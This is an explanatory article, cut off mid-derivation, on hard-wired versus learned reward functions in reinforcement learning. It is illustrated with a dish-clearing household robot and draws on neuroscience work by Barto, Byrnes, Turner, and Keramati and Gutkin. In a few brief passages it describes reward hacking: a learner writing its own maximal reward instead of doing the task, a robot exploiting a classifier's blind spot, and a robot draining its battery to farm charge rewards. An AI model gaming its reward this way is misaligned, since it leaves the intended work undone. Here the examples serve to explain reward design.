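# Hard-wired and learned rewards in reinforcement learning

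## What a reward is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, known as an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. It has to exist before the agent first acts, and it determines what the agent will learn to do.

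Designers can write some of these rules straight away. They know in advance what the signal from a battery gauge or a pressure sensor means, and a line or two of code turns it into a score. This kind of reward is hard-wired; psychologists and neuroscientists call it primary or innate. Other aims depend on recognising things, such as a tidy room or a ripe tomato. Recognition takes a perceptual model, a network that turns raw input such as camera pixels into features that represent things in the world, and someone has to train that network first. A reward function produced by fitting a model to data is a learned reward.

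The running example is a household robot whose job is to clear the dishes from a table. It has a battery gauge, force sensors in its arm and gripper, and a camera.

### The parts of an agent

At each time step, the robot receives an observation consisting of the gauge reading, the forces on its arm and fingers, and a camera image. The observation usually leaves out part of the world's state, such as a cup hidden behind the jug. The robot then picks an action, such as a set of motor commands, using its policy, the rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each possible action) to the current observation. One step later, the reward function returns a number, and a learning algorithm uses these numbers to change the policy.

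What the algorithm tries to make large is the return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come. Writing R for the reward and t for the time step, the return is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot will clear the table 100 steps after its next step and earn a reward of 1. With γ at 0.99, that reward adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ at 0.9, it adds less than 0.00003, which gives the robot almost no incentive to start. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a machine runs forever. For example, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

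A value function is a prediction of the return. The value of a state s is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts from s and follows its current policy:

V(s) = E[ G(t) | state at time t is s ]

One situation can have a higher reward than another but a lower value. If the reward function penalises low charge, a robot with a nearly flat battery half a metre from its charger gets a poor reward, but the value of its situation is decent because it can soon recharge. If its battery is half full and the only charger is behind a locked door, the reward is better but the value may well be worse. Agents mostly choose actions by value, since chasing the best immediate reward can cut them off from larger ones later. But reward is more basic than value, because value is a prediction of future reward.

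### Who computes the number

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to the environment, which returns observations and rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that, by convention, the formalism treats rewards as coming from the environment. Taken literally, this is misleading, because some circuit or piece of software has to compute the reward, and in an animal or a self-contained robot that machinery is inside the body.

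In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment contains a "critic" that maps states to reward signals. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, splits the environment into an external part, the world beyond the skin or casing, and an internal part, which contains the critic. A boundary labelled "organism" encloses both the critic and the learner. On this view, the agent is only the component that does the reward-based learning, and the rest of a robot, including its motors and gauges, belongs to that component's environment. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, use "agent" more loosely, for the whole creature, and say that all reward signals arise inside the agent. On their account, the signal for food depends on both the food and how full the animal already is.

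The critic should be drawn outside the learner, even when both run on the same chip, because the reward defines the task and the learner must not be able to set it at will. If the robot's learning code could write the reward directly, its best policy would be to write the largest number available and leave the dishes untouched.

The vocabulary is inconsistent, especially for "reward" and "critic". Psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as a piece of cheese, so Barto prefers "reward signal" for the number the learner receives. Engineers usually just call that number the "reward". According to a comment under *We need a field of reward function design*, one neuroscientist dislikes applying the term "reinforcement learning" to brains, partly because "reward" suggests something in the environment. "Critic" is more confusing, because Barto uses it for the thing that computes the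 reward, while most engineers now use it for the learned value function, which Barto calls the "adaptive critic" and places inside the learner.

Reinforcement learning theory offers little guidance on what reward the critic should compute. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, an online essay, complains that a 300-page textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Barto regards the same neglect as a strength, because the mathematics requires only a bounded function from states to numbers, so the theory could advance without assumptions about where rewards originate. I think both views are right, but the neglect matters more to a designer, who gets no help from the theory in specifying the robot's purpose.

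### Built-in and acquired rewards in animals

Psychologists have long distinguished primary reinforcers, which work without prior learning, from secondary reinforcers, which an animal learns to find rewarding. Food is a primary reinforcer. A tone that regularly comes before food starts out neutral and becomes a secondary reinforcer through the pairing. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull made this distinction the basis of a general theory of motivation. In his theory, a bodily deficit produces a drive, such as hunger or thirst, which energises behaviour. Behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely, and cues that predict the reduction become rewarding too. Hull drew the underlying idea from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's 1932 term for how a body keeps its internal conditions roughly steady. Barto reports that engineers commonly apply the same scheme to robots,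 monitoring variables such as power level and temperature and translating a reduction in drive directly into a reward.

A hard-wired reward does not have to correct a bodily deficit. Hull's claim that all behaviour traces back to primary drives failed, and Barto collects the evidence against it. Hungry rats will under some conditions explore a new space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Harlow and colleagues showed in 1950 that rhesus monkeys learn to unlatch a mechanical puzzle over many hours without being given food or water for it. Two facts count against the idea that exploring is a secondary reinforcer, rewarding only because it once led to food. Children explore soon after birth, before much pairing could have taken place, and a secondary reinforcer fades unless the primary one keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding. Barto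 and colleagues conclude that a reward for exploration evolved alongside the reward for eating. A rule that rewards the robot for improving its own predictions would also count as hard-wired, since the program can measure its prediction error from the start.

Researchers disagree about where the primary reward for food begins. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025) places it after the mouth, in signals from inside the body that reflect energy, nutrients and hydration. On this account, earlier signals help the animal learn and plan but do not sustain the behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that the reward from taste and smell is secondary, presumably learned. However, Barto cites an older observation that counts against this view, that animals have taste preferences from early infancy. If the interoceptive view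 is applied to the robot, the primary reward is the rise in stored charge, and the click of the charging plug is only a sign of it.

Estimates of how much of the brain this built-in machinery takes up are rough. Mineault and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a "steering subsystem" and a "learning subsystem". The steering subsystem is largely the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex and starts from scratch. Byrnes puts the learning subsystem at about 96% of the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly says that evolution built a learner and also "a teacher inside the same brain".

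### Three meanings of "learned reward"

Writers apply the phrase "learned reward", or something close to it, to three different things.

A learned value function can act as a source of reward. Suppose a fixed rule rewards a robot whenever its battery charge rises. After enough trips to the charging dock, the sight of the dock predicts reward, and the robot will work to bring it into view. Barto explains that an increase in predicted return itself acts as a reward, much as a secondary reinforcer does. Barto and colleagues even call a good value function a good "secondary reward function". The fixed rule still defines success, however. If someone unplugs the dock, the robot's charge stops rising there, the prediction fails, and the dock gradually loses its learned value.

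A reward can also come from a function that someone fits to data. Nobody can write down in pixels what a cleared table looks like, so an engineer can instead collect images, have a person label each one as success or failure, train a classifier on the labels, and use its output as the reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) did roughly this on a real robot, with only 50 to 75 yes-or-no questions to a person. The classifier's mistakes then become part of the goal. If it misses white plates on a white tablecloth, the robot gets full reward for leaving them there, and a well-trained value function will accurately predict that undeserved reward. Further practice will not expose the error, so correcting it takes new labels or some other outside check.

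A reward function can also be called hard-wired when a search has selected it over many agent lifetimes. The search lets agents learn under different candidate functions and keeps the one whose agents score best on a separate measure of fitness, as natural selection favors traits that increase reproductive success. The selected function depends on data from those earlier agents, but not on data from the agent that ends up using it, so that agent's reward is fixed from the first step.

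From here on, "learned reward" means only a reward function fitted to data, usually on top of a trained perceptual model. Unlike a value function, whose errors are corrected using the reward, a learned reward can be corrected only with data, so it depends on whoever supplies that data.

Whether animals have learned rewards in this narrow sense is an open question. De Font Reaulx contrasts a nativist view, in which reward in the brain consists of signals from primary reinforcers such as food and harm, with a goal-based view, in which it can be the achievement of acquired goals such as truth or the well-being of one's children. The best-studied case for acquired rewards is songbirds. Mineault and colleagues describe how a young bird memorizes its tutor's song and then practises against that memory. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its song comes out better than expected and fire less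 when it comes out worse. Mineault and colleagues classify this as secondary reward, but they use that term for any reward that the genes do not encode. The tutor's song seems to be the standard itself, so it looks more like a learned reward than like the sight of a charging dock.

### What the robot can score on its first day

The robot's designer might wish to reward several things, and they differ in what the computation needs.

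| Aim | What the reward function needs |
|---|---|
| Keep the battery charged | Battery gauge |
| Avoid hard knocks | Force sensors and a threshold |
| Hold something in the gripper | Force sensors in the fingers |
| Hold a dish, and not a telephone | Camera and a trained perceptual model |
| Clear the table | Camera and a trained perceptual model |

The first three rewards can run as soon as the robot starts up, but none of them is for the robot's actual job. The reward for that job is the task reward, in the bottom row. The grip signal comes closest to it, because picking up a dish involves holding something, but a robot with only that reward would do just as well by holding a table leg.

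This difficulty is easy to miss in simulation, where the training program has access to the full state and can use the position of every plate to compute any of the five rewards exactly. In the real world, scoring how well a robot did a task can be a hard perceptual problem of its own, as *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) observes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) likewise notes that dense rewards, which track progress during a task, usually need privileged information that exists only in simulation.

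Instead of working out the task reward from camera images, the designer could read it from added sensors, such as scales under the table or a radio tag in every plate. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists instrumenting the environment among the known options, along with building a complete computer vision system and writing task-specific rules for pixels, and describes many of these solutions as manual and tedious. The designer would have to install scales under each new table, and they would not help with a different task, such as folding laundry.

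Even a good image model may not be enough if it works from one image at a time. A table looks equally bare before anyone has laid it and after the robot has cleared it, so a robot rewarded for a bare table would get the full reward in the first case without doing any work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, make the general point that progress depends on history and that similar-looking states can mean different things.

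The designer does not have to train the perceptual model from scratch. Vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text, can compare a camera image with a sentence such as "the table is clear" and return a score without any task-specific labels. This weakens but does not remove the premise that perception has to wait. Zhang and colleagues regard the score as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated reward, and say that it often needs normalising or thresholding before use. *RoboReward* (January 2026) tested open and proprietary models on data from real robots and found none that excelled across tasks. Its own model, trained for the purpose, led to better learning on a real robot than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but rewards that people supplied by hand worked better still. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

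## Which rewards can work before perception is trained

The robot cannot score a cleared table on its first day, partly because tables are harder to measure than batteries. A more specific reason is that the designer of a fixed reward rule must specify which signal it uses, and before training, no signal inside the camera network represents a table or a dish.

### Why a fixed rule cannot read an untrained network

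The designer of the battery rule knows from the wiring diagram which line carries the gauge reading. A rule about dishes would most naturally take its input from whatever part of the camera network responds to dishes. But a network that learns from scratch starts with random weights, and training determines which of its internal units, if any, will respond to dishes, so there is no such unit to connect the rule to when the designer writes it.

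A small network makes the point exact. Suppose one layer of k hidden units sits between the camera and the outputs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a simple nonlinear function σ, and each output is a weighted sum of the units' activities:

h = σ(Wx + b),  y = Vh

Here x is the list of pixel values, W and b hold the incoming weights and offsets, h is the list of activities, and V holds the outgoing weights. Now swap units 17 and 40, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The output y stays the same for every image, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. This is true of any reordering. If P is the matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ the matrix that undoes it, then

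V Pᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) = V σ(Wx + b)

The k units in a layer can be arranged in k! ways that all compute the same function. Three units have 6 orderings, and 512 units have about 10^1166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of 10^3498 for a modest network with three layers of 512 units, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

They add that only the random seed determines which of these equivalent arrangements a training run reaches. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random starting weights favour no unit over another, and that gradient training preserves this symmetry. So if exactly one unit in a layer of 512 ends up responding to dishes, it is equally likely to be any of them. If the designer wired the reward to unit 17 before training, there would be a 1 in 512 chance that this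 was the dish unit. Otherwise, the robot might be rewarded for seeing something else, such as vertical edges or the colour of the curtains.

If an engineer fixed the random seed and repeated an earlier run with the same images in the same order, the dish unit would appear in the same place. But finding that place takes a complete training run, and a robot that learns from its own camera will not see the same images twice.

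Reordering is also the mildest form of the problem. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that features can move between layers, and layers can change scale, without changing what the network computes. A network may also represent "dish" across many units, split it into separate concepts for plates and cups, or never learn it.

The argument applies to hidden units, whose roles emerge during training. But if the designer trains an output unit on labels, they can decide beforehand that output 1 should be high for pictures of dishes, so its location and intended meaning are both known. Image classifiers and many learned rewards work this way. However, output 1 returns noise until the network has trained on enough labelled pictures. A hard-wired reward therefore needs a signal that has a known location and already carries the right information. The battery gauge and the force sensors meet both conditions.

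### Byrnes's case from the brain

A similar problem arises in evolution, because genes lay down circuits before the animal has seen anything. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (revised January 2026), Byrnes gives the example of a mouse. A dark blob that expands in the upper part of the mouse's view often means an incoming bird, and the genome connects a detector for such blobs to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that this detector cannot be in the visual cortex, which is part of what he calls the learning subsystem, because the cortex may never learn the pattern, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons would store it.

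The mouse has a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Byrnes counts it as part of the steering subsystem and places the detector there. He sees the same duplication in other senses. Taste signals go to both the gustatory cortex and a nucleus in the medulla, and a fruit fly's smell signals go to both the mushroom body, which learns, and the lateral horn. Byrnes says he would deliberately build both kinds of processing into an artificial agent. The innate processor can trigger fixed reactions, while the learned one can pick up patterns too specific for evolution to have built in, such as the smell of a particular tree. He disagrees with David Linden, whose book *Accidental Mind* treats the duplication as a sign of clumsy evolutionary design.

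The mouse experiments fit this account fairly well. *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* describes the usual test, which Yilmaz and Meister developed. A dark disk expands rapidly on a grey background, and the mouse runs or freezes. According to *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway*, these responses depend on neurons in the superior colliculus. The signal then passes through the thalamus to the amygdala, and damage to the amygdala blocks all of these responses. *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses* traces the circuit back to the eye, where destroying one type of motion-sensing cell eliminated the reaction. So the detector begins at a sensor whose position the genome can specify.

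The cortex still has some influence. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, a review, describes experiments in which activating the connections from visual cortex to the colliculus was enough to make a mouse stop moving, as a flashing light does, and silencing neurons in the cortex weakened the reaction to the light. The innate detector works before the mouse has learned anything about birds, but it raises false alarms that learning has to correct. *Atypical cortical feedback underlies failure to process contextual information* notes that in autumn many looming shadows come from falling leaves. A mouse that fled from each of them would waste a lot of effort.

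All of these experiments measure a reflex. They show that a fixed detector can trigger behaviour without trained perception, but not that its signal also acts as a reward. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites evidence closer to reward. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea.

Chen and Macosko's main evidence comes from recent atlases of the mouse brain. The hypothalamus, brainstem and neighbouring deep regions contain the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex has far more neurons but largely repeats the same types. They infer that each innate rule needs its own specialised circuit, whereas a general learner mostly needs more copies of one design. The inference is indirect, and their review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They also acknowledge that the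 deep regions control breathing and swallowing, so much of the variety may have nothing to do with reward.

### Turner's essay and the replies

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applies the argument to human motives in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). He imagines a designer who wants an AI to value trees and plans to reward it according to how many trees it believes exist. Before training, nobody can write a program that reliably finds that belief inside the network. Turner thinks the genome faces the same problem with concepts such as death, family and social status. These concepts probably do not form at a predictable "neural address", so genes cannot wire fear directly to the thought of death. He makes an exception for sensory signals. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so the genome could attach a detector for cute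 faces to them.

Turner sets out three possibilities. Evolution may have found a way for the genome to directly access abstract concepts that AI designers could copy, it may have found a way they could not copy, or the genome may have no direct access to most of these concepts. He favours the last. He first put the chance that the genome directly accesses several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

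A fixed wire could still reach a learned concept if concepts formed in predictable positions relative to one another. Edge detectors form early in the visual pathway, shape detectors form further along, and perhaps the concept of a person reliably comes after those. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A wire that found the right place in a sighted brain would miss it in theirs, yet blind people care about others too. A commenter on Turner's essay objects that a different physical layout may still run the same algorithm. I think Turner's reply is a good argument against a wire to a fixed spot, but not against a mechanism that searches for the concept.

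Another commenter proposes such a search, in which the genome could in effect store a few pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect to whichever neuron responds most strongly to them. Turner accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts it would work in a brain. A robot's designer can do it quite easily by showing a trained network some pictures of dishes and seeing which units respond. But this requires a trained network, so the method can't give the robot a dish reward on its first day.

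Another reply is that animals were regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those older systems, its concepts become connected to them as they form, so the genome never has to locate the concepts. A later review calls the essay's omission of these systems its central confusion. Turner conceded that he should have discussed the older circuitry, but asked what evidence shows that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

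Other commenters point to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick comes to follow the first large moving thing it sees, usually its parent. A simple innate cue picks out roughly the right object while learned perception is still developing. Turner replies that imprinting relies on sensory cues, which he never claimed were inaccessible. Another proposal is that the brain starts with a coarse, hard-coded model of the world containing concepts such as "other humans", and that learning only refines it. A reward could use those concepts from the start. But someone would have to write that coarse model for the robot, and would again face the problem of defining a dish in pixels.

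The replies weaken the claim in Turner's title more than they weaken the rule for robot designers. Most of them describe how innate signals might become connected to a concept during or after learning. The mechanisms that work from the first step of learning rely on sensory cues or hard-coded perception. It remains an open question whether the genome can ever access abstract concepts, and the dispute is partly about words, since people may disagree about whether a roundabout method counts as direct specification.

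Another argument for simple innate rewards is based on the size of the genome. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. The commenter notes that humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Genome size limits how many rules can be innate, but according to the address argument, even a very long rule would be limited in what it could read.

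### Whether similar networks would provide an address

In artificial networks, researchers can check how predictable the learned features are. Bürgin and colleagues note that separate training runs often produce much the same features in a given layer and differ mainly in which unit carries which feature. Ainsworth and colleagues match units across two trained networks by running the same data through both and pairing the units with the most similar activity, or, with a faster method, by comparing only the weights. After reordering the units to match, they could blend the weights of two separately trained image classifiers in any proportion without a drop in performance.

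A designer can therefore carry an address found in one robot over to another. If unit 212 responds to dishes in robot A, the designer matches robot B's units to robot A's and attaches the reward to the corresponding unit in B. However, both networks must have the same architecture and already be trained, so the method cannot supply an address before training.

As *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out, existing evidence shows only that suitable reorderings exist for each pair of networks, not that each network has a single reordering that aligns it with all the others. The pairwise result is enough for the designer, since each new robot only has to match robot A.

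There is a way to make the units differ before training. Bürgin and colleagues analyse layers whose effective weights are

F + D ⊙ W

where F and D are fixed parts of the architecture, W contains the trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting an entry of D to zero, for example, locks that connection at whatever constant F holds. Different units then have different fixed connections, so a feature that one unit can compute with small trainable weights may need large ones in another. Training tends to favour small weights, which can push a feature towards the same unit in every run.

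This does not always work, because camera images are redundant. A unit with no connection to one pixel can often infer that pixel's brightness from its neighbours, so two units with different wiring may still be able to compute the same features about as easily. Even when the method works, the designer has to train one network to find out which unit comes to respond to dishes. In the next robot, a wire to that unit would carry noise until the feature formed. Copying the trained network's weights would usually be simpler.

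### Why some reward is needed early

If the designer gives the robot no reward until its perception is ready, nothing will discourage it from damaging things in the meantime. A robot that moves at random might break its gripper or a window before it can recognise either. Chen and Macosko similarly note that innate circuits spare animals the risk and delay of trial and error. Asterisk explains that survival would be a poor reward for a young animal because the animal might die before it could learn anything from it, whereas pain comes much sooner. Learning from a penalty still requires some painful experience, and Byrnes suggests that reflexes are better where a single mistake could be fatal. A robot's equivalent of a reflex is an automatic motor cut-off.

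Early rewards also influence what data the robot collects. A robot that spends its first week facing a wall will collect images of little else. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably necessary early in training but may not be enough, because a curious agent could spend forever finding patterns in clouds and ignore people. He cites evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention towards faces and speech, and he expects that artificial agents will need something similar, perhaps only at the start, though he says he is unsure. A small reward for holding things would lead the table robot to collect many close-up images of objects it can pick up, which would help train a network that later has to recognise dishes.

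Finally, a fixed signal can provide labels. The force sensors detect at every moment whether the fingers are holding something. If the robot stores each reading with the camera image from the same moment, it builds up a set of labelled pictures without human effort. The signal does not have to be a reward, since the program only has to record it, but making it one helps because the robot then grips things more often and collects more examples.

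### Training perception first and adding reward later

Language models are a counterexample. Developers first train them to predict text, with no reward for achieving anything in the world. They use reinforcement learning only afterwards, when the network has formed many useful concepts. The same approach works with camera input. A company can train a network on recorded video of kitchens, then build a reward that uses the trained network.

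Some theories of the brain also separate learning concepts from learning their value. In the theoretical model in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025), concepts can form through passive observation without any emotional drive. They acquire value later, by being active at the same time as a built-in response such as pleasure at a sweet taste. Wang still gives raw sensations a fixed value from the start, because there are no concepts yet to attach value to.

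The counterexample shows that perception can be trained without reward, but not that an agent can safely gather its own training data without reward. People wrote the text that language models learn from and chose where to point the cameras in the kitchens. In doing so, they did the job that Byrnes assigns to innate drives. Nothing was at risk either, because the network took no actions while it learned to predict.

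The claim that an agent needs hard-wired rewards holds mainly for agents that have to act while their perception is being trained. Newborn animals are the clearest case. A robot with a new kind of touch-sensitive skin might be another, if no recordings from such a skin exist and the robot has to make its own. The claim does not hold for agents whose perception can be trained beforehand on existing data, such as language models. Asterisk accepts a related limit on Byrnes's theory, which would have little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out not to need a brain-like design.

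The household robot now falls mostly into the second group, because its maker can start from a pretrained vision model. It should still have a battery reward and a penalty for hard knocks, because both matter in their own right and are easy to measure. If its new home contains objects that the vision model handles badly, the other reasons for early rewards partly apply again.

### When the representation keeps changing

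Pretraining solves the address problem only while the network stays the same. Suppose the designer finds a unit that responds to dishes and writes a rule that gives full reward when its activity is below 0.5. A single plate produces an activity of 0.8, so the rule works. The robot then moves to a new home, where its camera network keeps learning.

Many networks use units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and otherwise output the sum. Further training could halve the incoming weights and offset of the dish unit and double its outgoing weights. The network's outputs would stay the same, but a plate would now produce an activity of 0.4 in that unit. The robot would get full reward for leaving the plate on the table, although nobody had changed the reward rule.

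The rest of the network still works because its weights changed together, but the reward rule stayed fixed and no longer fits its input. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines may have this problem, because its built-in cost module cannot change but, on one reading, receives representations that keep changing as the system learns.

How quickly this would happen in practice is unclear. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports that a single reordering of units can align two networks at successive stages of their training, which suggests that units tend to keep their roles as training continues. But a unit's scale can change even if its role doesn't, and that is enough to make a threshold stop working.

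The simplest remedy is to keep two copies of the perceptual model. The reward uses a frozen copy, while the policy uses one that continues to learn. The robot then has to run two networks on every image, and any dishes the frozen copy misses will never count in the reward, however well the other copy learns to recognise them.

The designer could instead replace the frozen copy from time to time and number each version. After each replacement, the designer has to fit the reward rule to the new representation and test it on a fixed set of labelled pictures. Rewards stored from earlier experience may no longer agree with the new rule, so the robot has to recompute them from saved images or discard them. Its value function also needs retraining, because it learned to predict the old reward. The battery rule avoids these problems because nothing the robot learns changes what the gauge measures,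 although the gauge may need recalibrating as the battery ages.

### Candidate rewards for the robot

A fixed signal can still stop tracking what it is supposed to track. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has warmed, the timing of the migration and the timing of plant growth have diverged. A force threshold has a similar weakness, since it cannot distinguish a collision from a firm push on a stiff drawer.

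Some rewards can use the camera before perception is trained, because its pixels are sensors in known positions and a designer can write simple rules for them. For example, the rule for a face-like pattern in the table below detects two dark patches above a third, much as the mouse's visual system detects looming shadows. The error rates in the table are rough judgements based on how each signal works, not measurements.

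| Signal | Is there a sensor? | Can the rule be written by hand? | How often would it err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery level | Yes, the gauge | Yes, as a score for the reading | Rarely, though the gauge drifts as the battery ages |
| Contact force | Yes, in the arm and gripper | Yes, as a penalty above a threshold | Sometimes, because a firm push can look like a collision |
| Face-like pattern | Yes, but only as raw camera pixels | Roughly, as an arrangement of light and dark patches | Often, because wall sockets can trigger it and it misses faces in profile |
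| Cleared table | Only as raw camera pixels, unless someone adds scales or tags | Not from pixels | Useless before training; afterwards it depends on the model and its data |
| Satisfied user | No, only indirect signs such as a smile or a button press | Only for a stand-in, such as the button | Unknown and probably often, because people may be polite or forget to press the button |

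## Turning hunger, satiation and pain into a reward

A battery gauge gives the robot a usable signal on its first day, but the designer still has to choose a formula that turns readings into rewards. The obvious formulas encourage the wrong behaviour. If the robot earns a point for every step with a full battery and γ is 0.99, staying plugged in for ever is worth 100 points, which outweighs the single point for clearing a table. If it earns a point whenever its charge rises, it can deliberately run the battery down and recharge to earn more points.

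A better formula gives the robot no reward for staying full and a negative reward as its energy runs down. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed such a formula as a theory of animal motivation, and much of the later work on robots and simulated animals builds on it.

### From a gauge reading to a drive

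Keramati and Gutkin turn Hull's notion of a drive into a formula. Each regulated quantity, such as stored energy or temperature, has a setpoint, the level at which it should stay. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its setpoints:

D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m are constants that the designer chooses. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

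R(t+1) = D(t) − D(t+1)

With several quantities, the formula gives the Euclidean (straight-line) distance only when m = n = 2, the values used in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025). Keramati and Gutkin write that m = n = 1 gives the Euclidean distance, but this holds only for a single quantity. With several, those values make the formula add up the deviations.

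To match animal behaviour, Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its deviation from the setpoint. In this example, the battery's setpoint is 10 and each charge adds 2 units.

| Level before charging | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

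The same 2 units of charge are worth five times as much to a robot at level 4 as to one at level 8. This difference comes from the exponents, since with m = n = 2 the reward would be exactly 2 at both levels. Rats similarly work harder for food the longer they have gone without it.

The squared drive also makes the robot cautious. At level 4, a charger that always adds 2 units earns a reward of 20. A charger that adds either 4 units or nothing, with equal probability, earns 32 or 0, for an average of 16. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent choosing between two compartments with equal average outcomes, and it learned to prefer the one with less variation. Their explanation is that rare, large deviations can be fatal while frequent small ones are not.

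A second need can reduce the reward for the same charge. Suppose the robot's motor temperature is 5 units from its setpoint and charging doesn't change it. With the battery at level 4, the drive is √(6⁴ + 5⁴), or about 43.8, before charging and √(4⁴ + 5⁴), or about 29.7, afterwards. The reward for the charge has dropped from 20 to about 14, although the battery was just as low. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to competition between motives in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

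A designer who doesn't want this effect can remove it by setting m to 1, which makes each need contribute a separate term. The designer also has to put the quantities on comparable scales, since a deviation of 5 degrees isn't equivalent to one of 5% of charge. An earlier model by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto weighted each drive by priority and gave more weight to resources that were hard to find. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) leaves out such weights, partly because its agent learns by exploring how scarce each resource is.

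### Satiation

In the last row of the table, a charge at level 10 earns −4. The robot therefore learns to unplug when it is full, without a separate rule for stopping. In *Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, a simulated agent with variables for nutrition, stamina and restlessness also adjusts the value of a resource to its need. They found that this adjustment helped the agent learn faster and made its patterns of behaviour more stable.

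The formula treats a surplus like a deficit, so a robot at level 12 would earn 4 for letting its battery drain to 10. This is sensible for temperature, where both extremes do damage, but it wastes energy when the battery has a circuit that prevents overcharging. The designer can instead use a one-sided drive, which is zero at or above the setpoint and rises only below it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that a sated agent would not drive itself back to the threshold of hunger. It also arrives at Keramati and Gutkin's reward by a different route, treating the deficit as a stock that the agent carries along and finding the reward that lets ordinary reinforcement learning control it.

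Adding a bonus for the act of charging upsets satiation. Keramati and Gutkin use such a bonus, T, to model overeating of very palatable food:

R = D(before) − D(after) + T

With a squared drive, adding a bonus T to the reward for a meal of size K is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If the designer adds a bonus of 4 for docking and each charge adds 2 units, the robot behaves as though its setpoint were 11 instead of 10. In the simulation, agents offered the palatable food settled above the original setpoint and ate more in total, though both foods had the same nutritional content.

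Animals also have to compute a reward before they digest anything. In a 1969 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, then slowed down as their thirst eased. The second group never switched. Yet in a related test, animals stopped responding after the same amount of water by either route.

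Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain calculates the reward from a taste-based estimate of the water's effect, while the drive itself follows the actual effect. Saccharin would then be rewarding because its taste leads to an overestimate. But they probably go too far in assuming that water in the stomach gives no reward at all. Yoshida and colleagues' review cites a 2022 study that separated the effect of taste from that of rehydration and found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better. The robot's designer can avoid errors of estimation by basing the reward on the gauge, which registers new charge within seconds. Rewarding the click of the plug would allow the same kind of error as saccharin, because the plug also clicks in a dead socket.

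### Why the reward has to be discounted

Over time, a robot that maximises these rewards also keeps its body close to the setpoints. To see why, write D₀ for the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, so together it contributes −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)D₂, and the same pattern continues:

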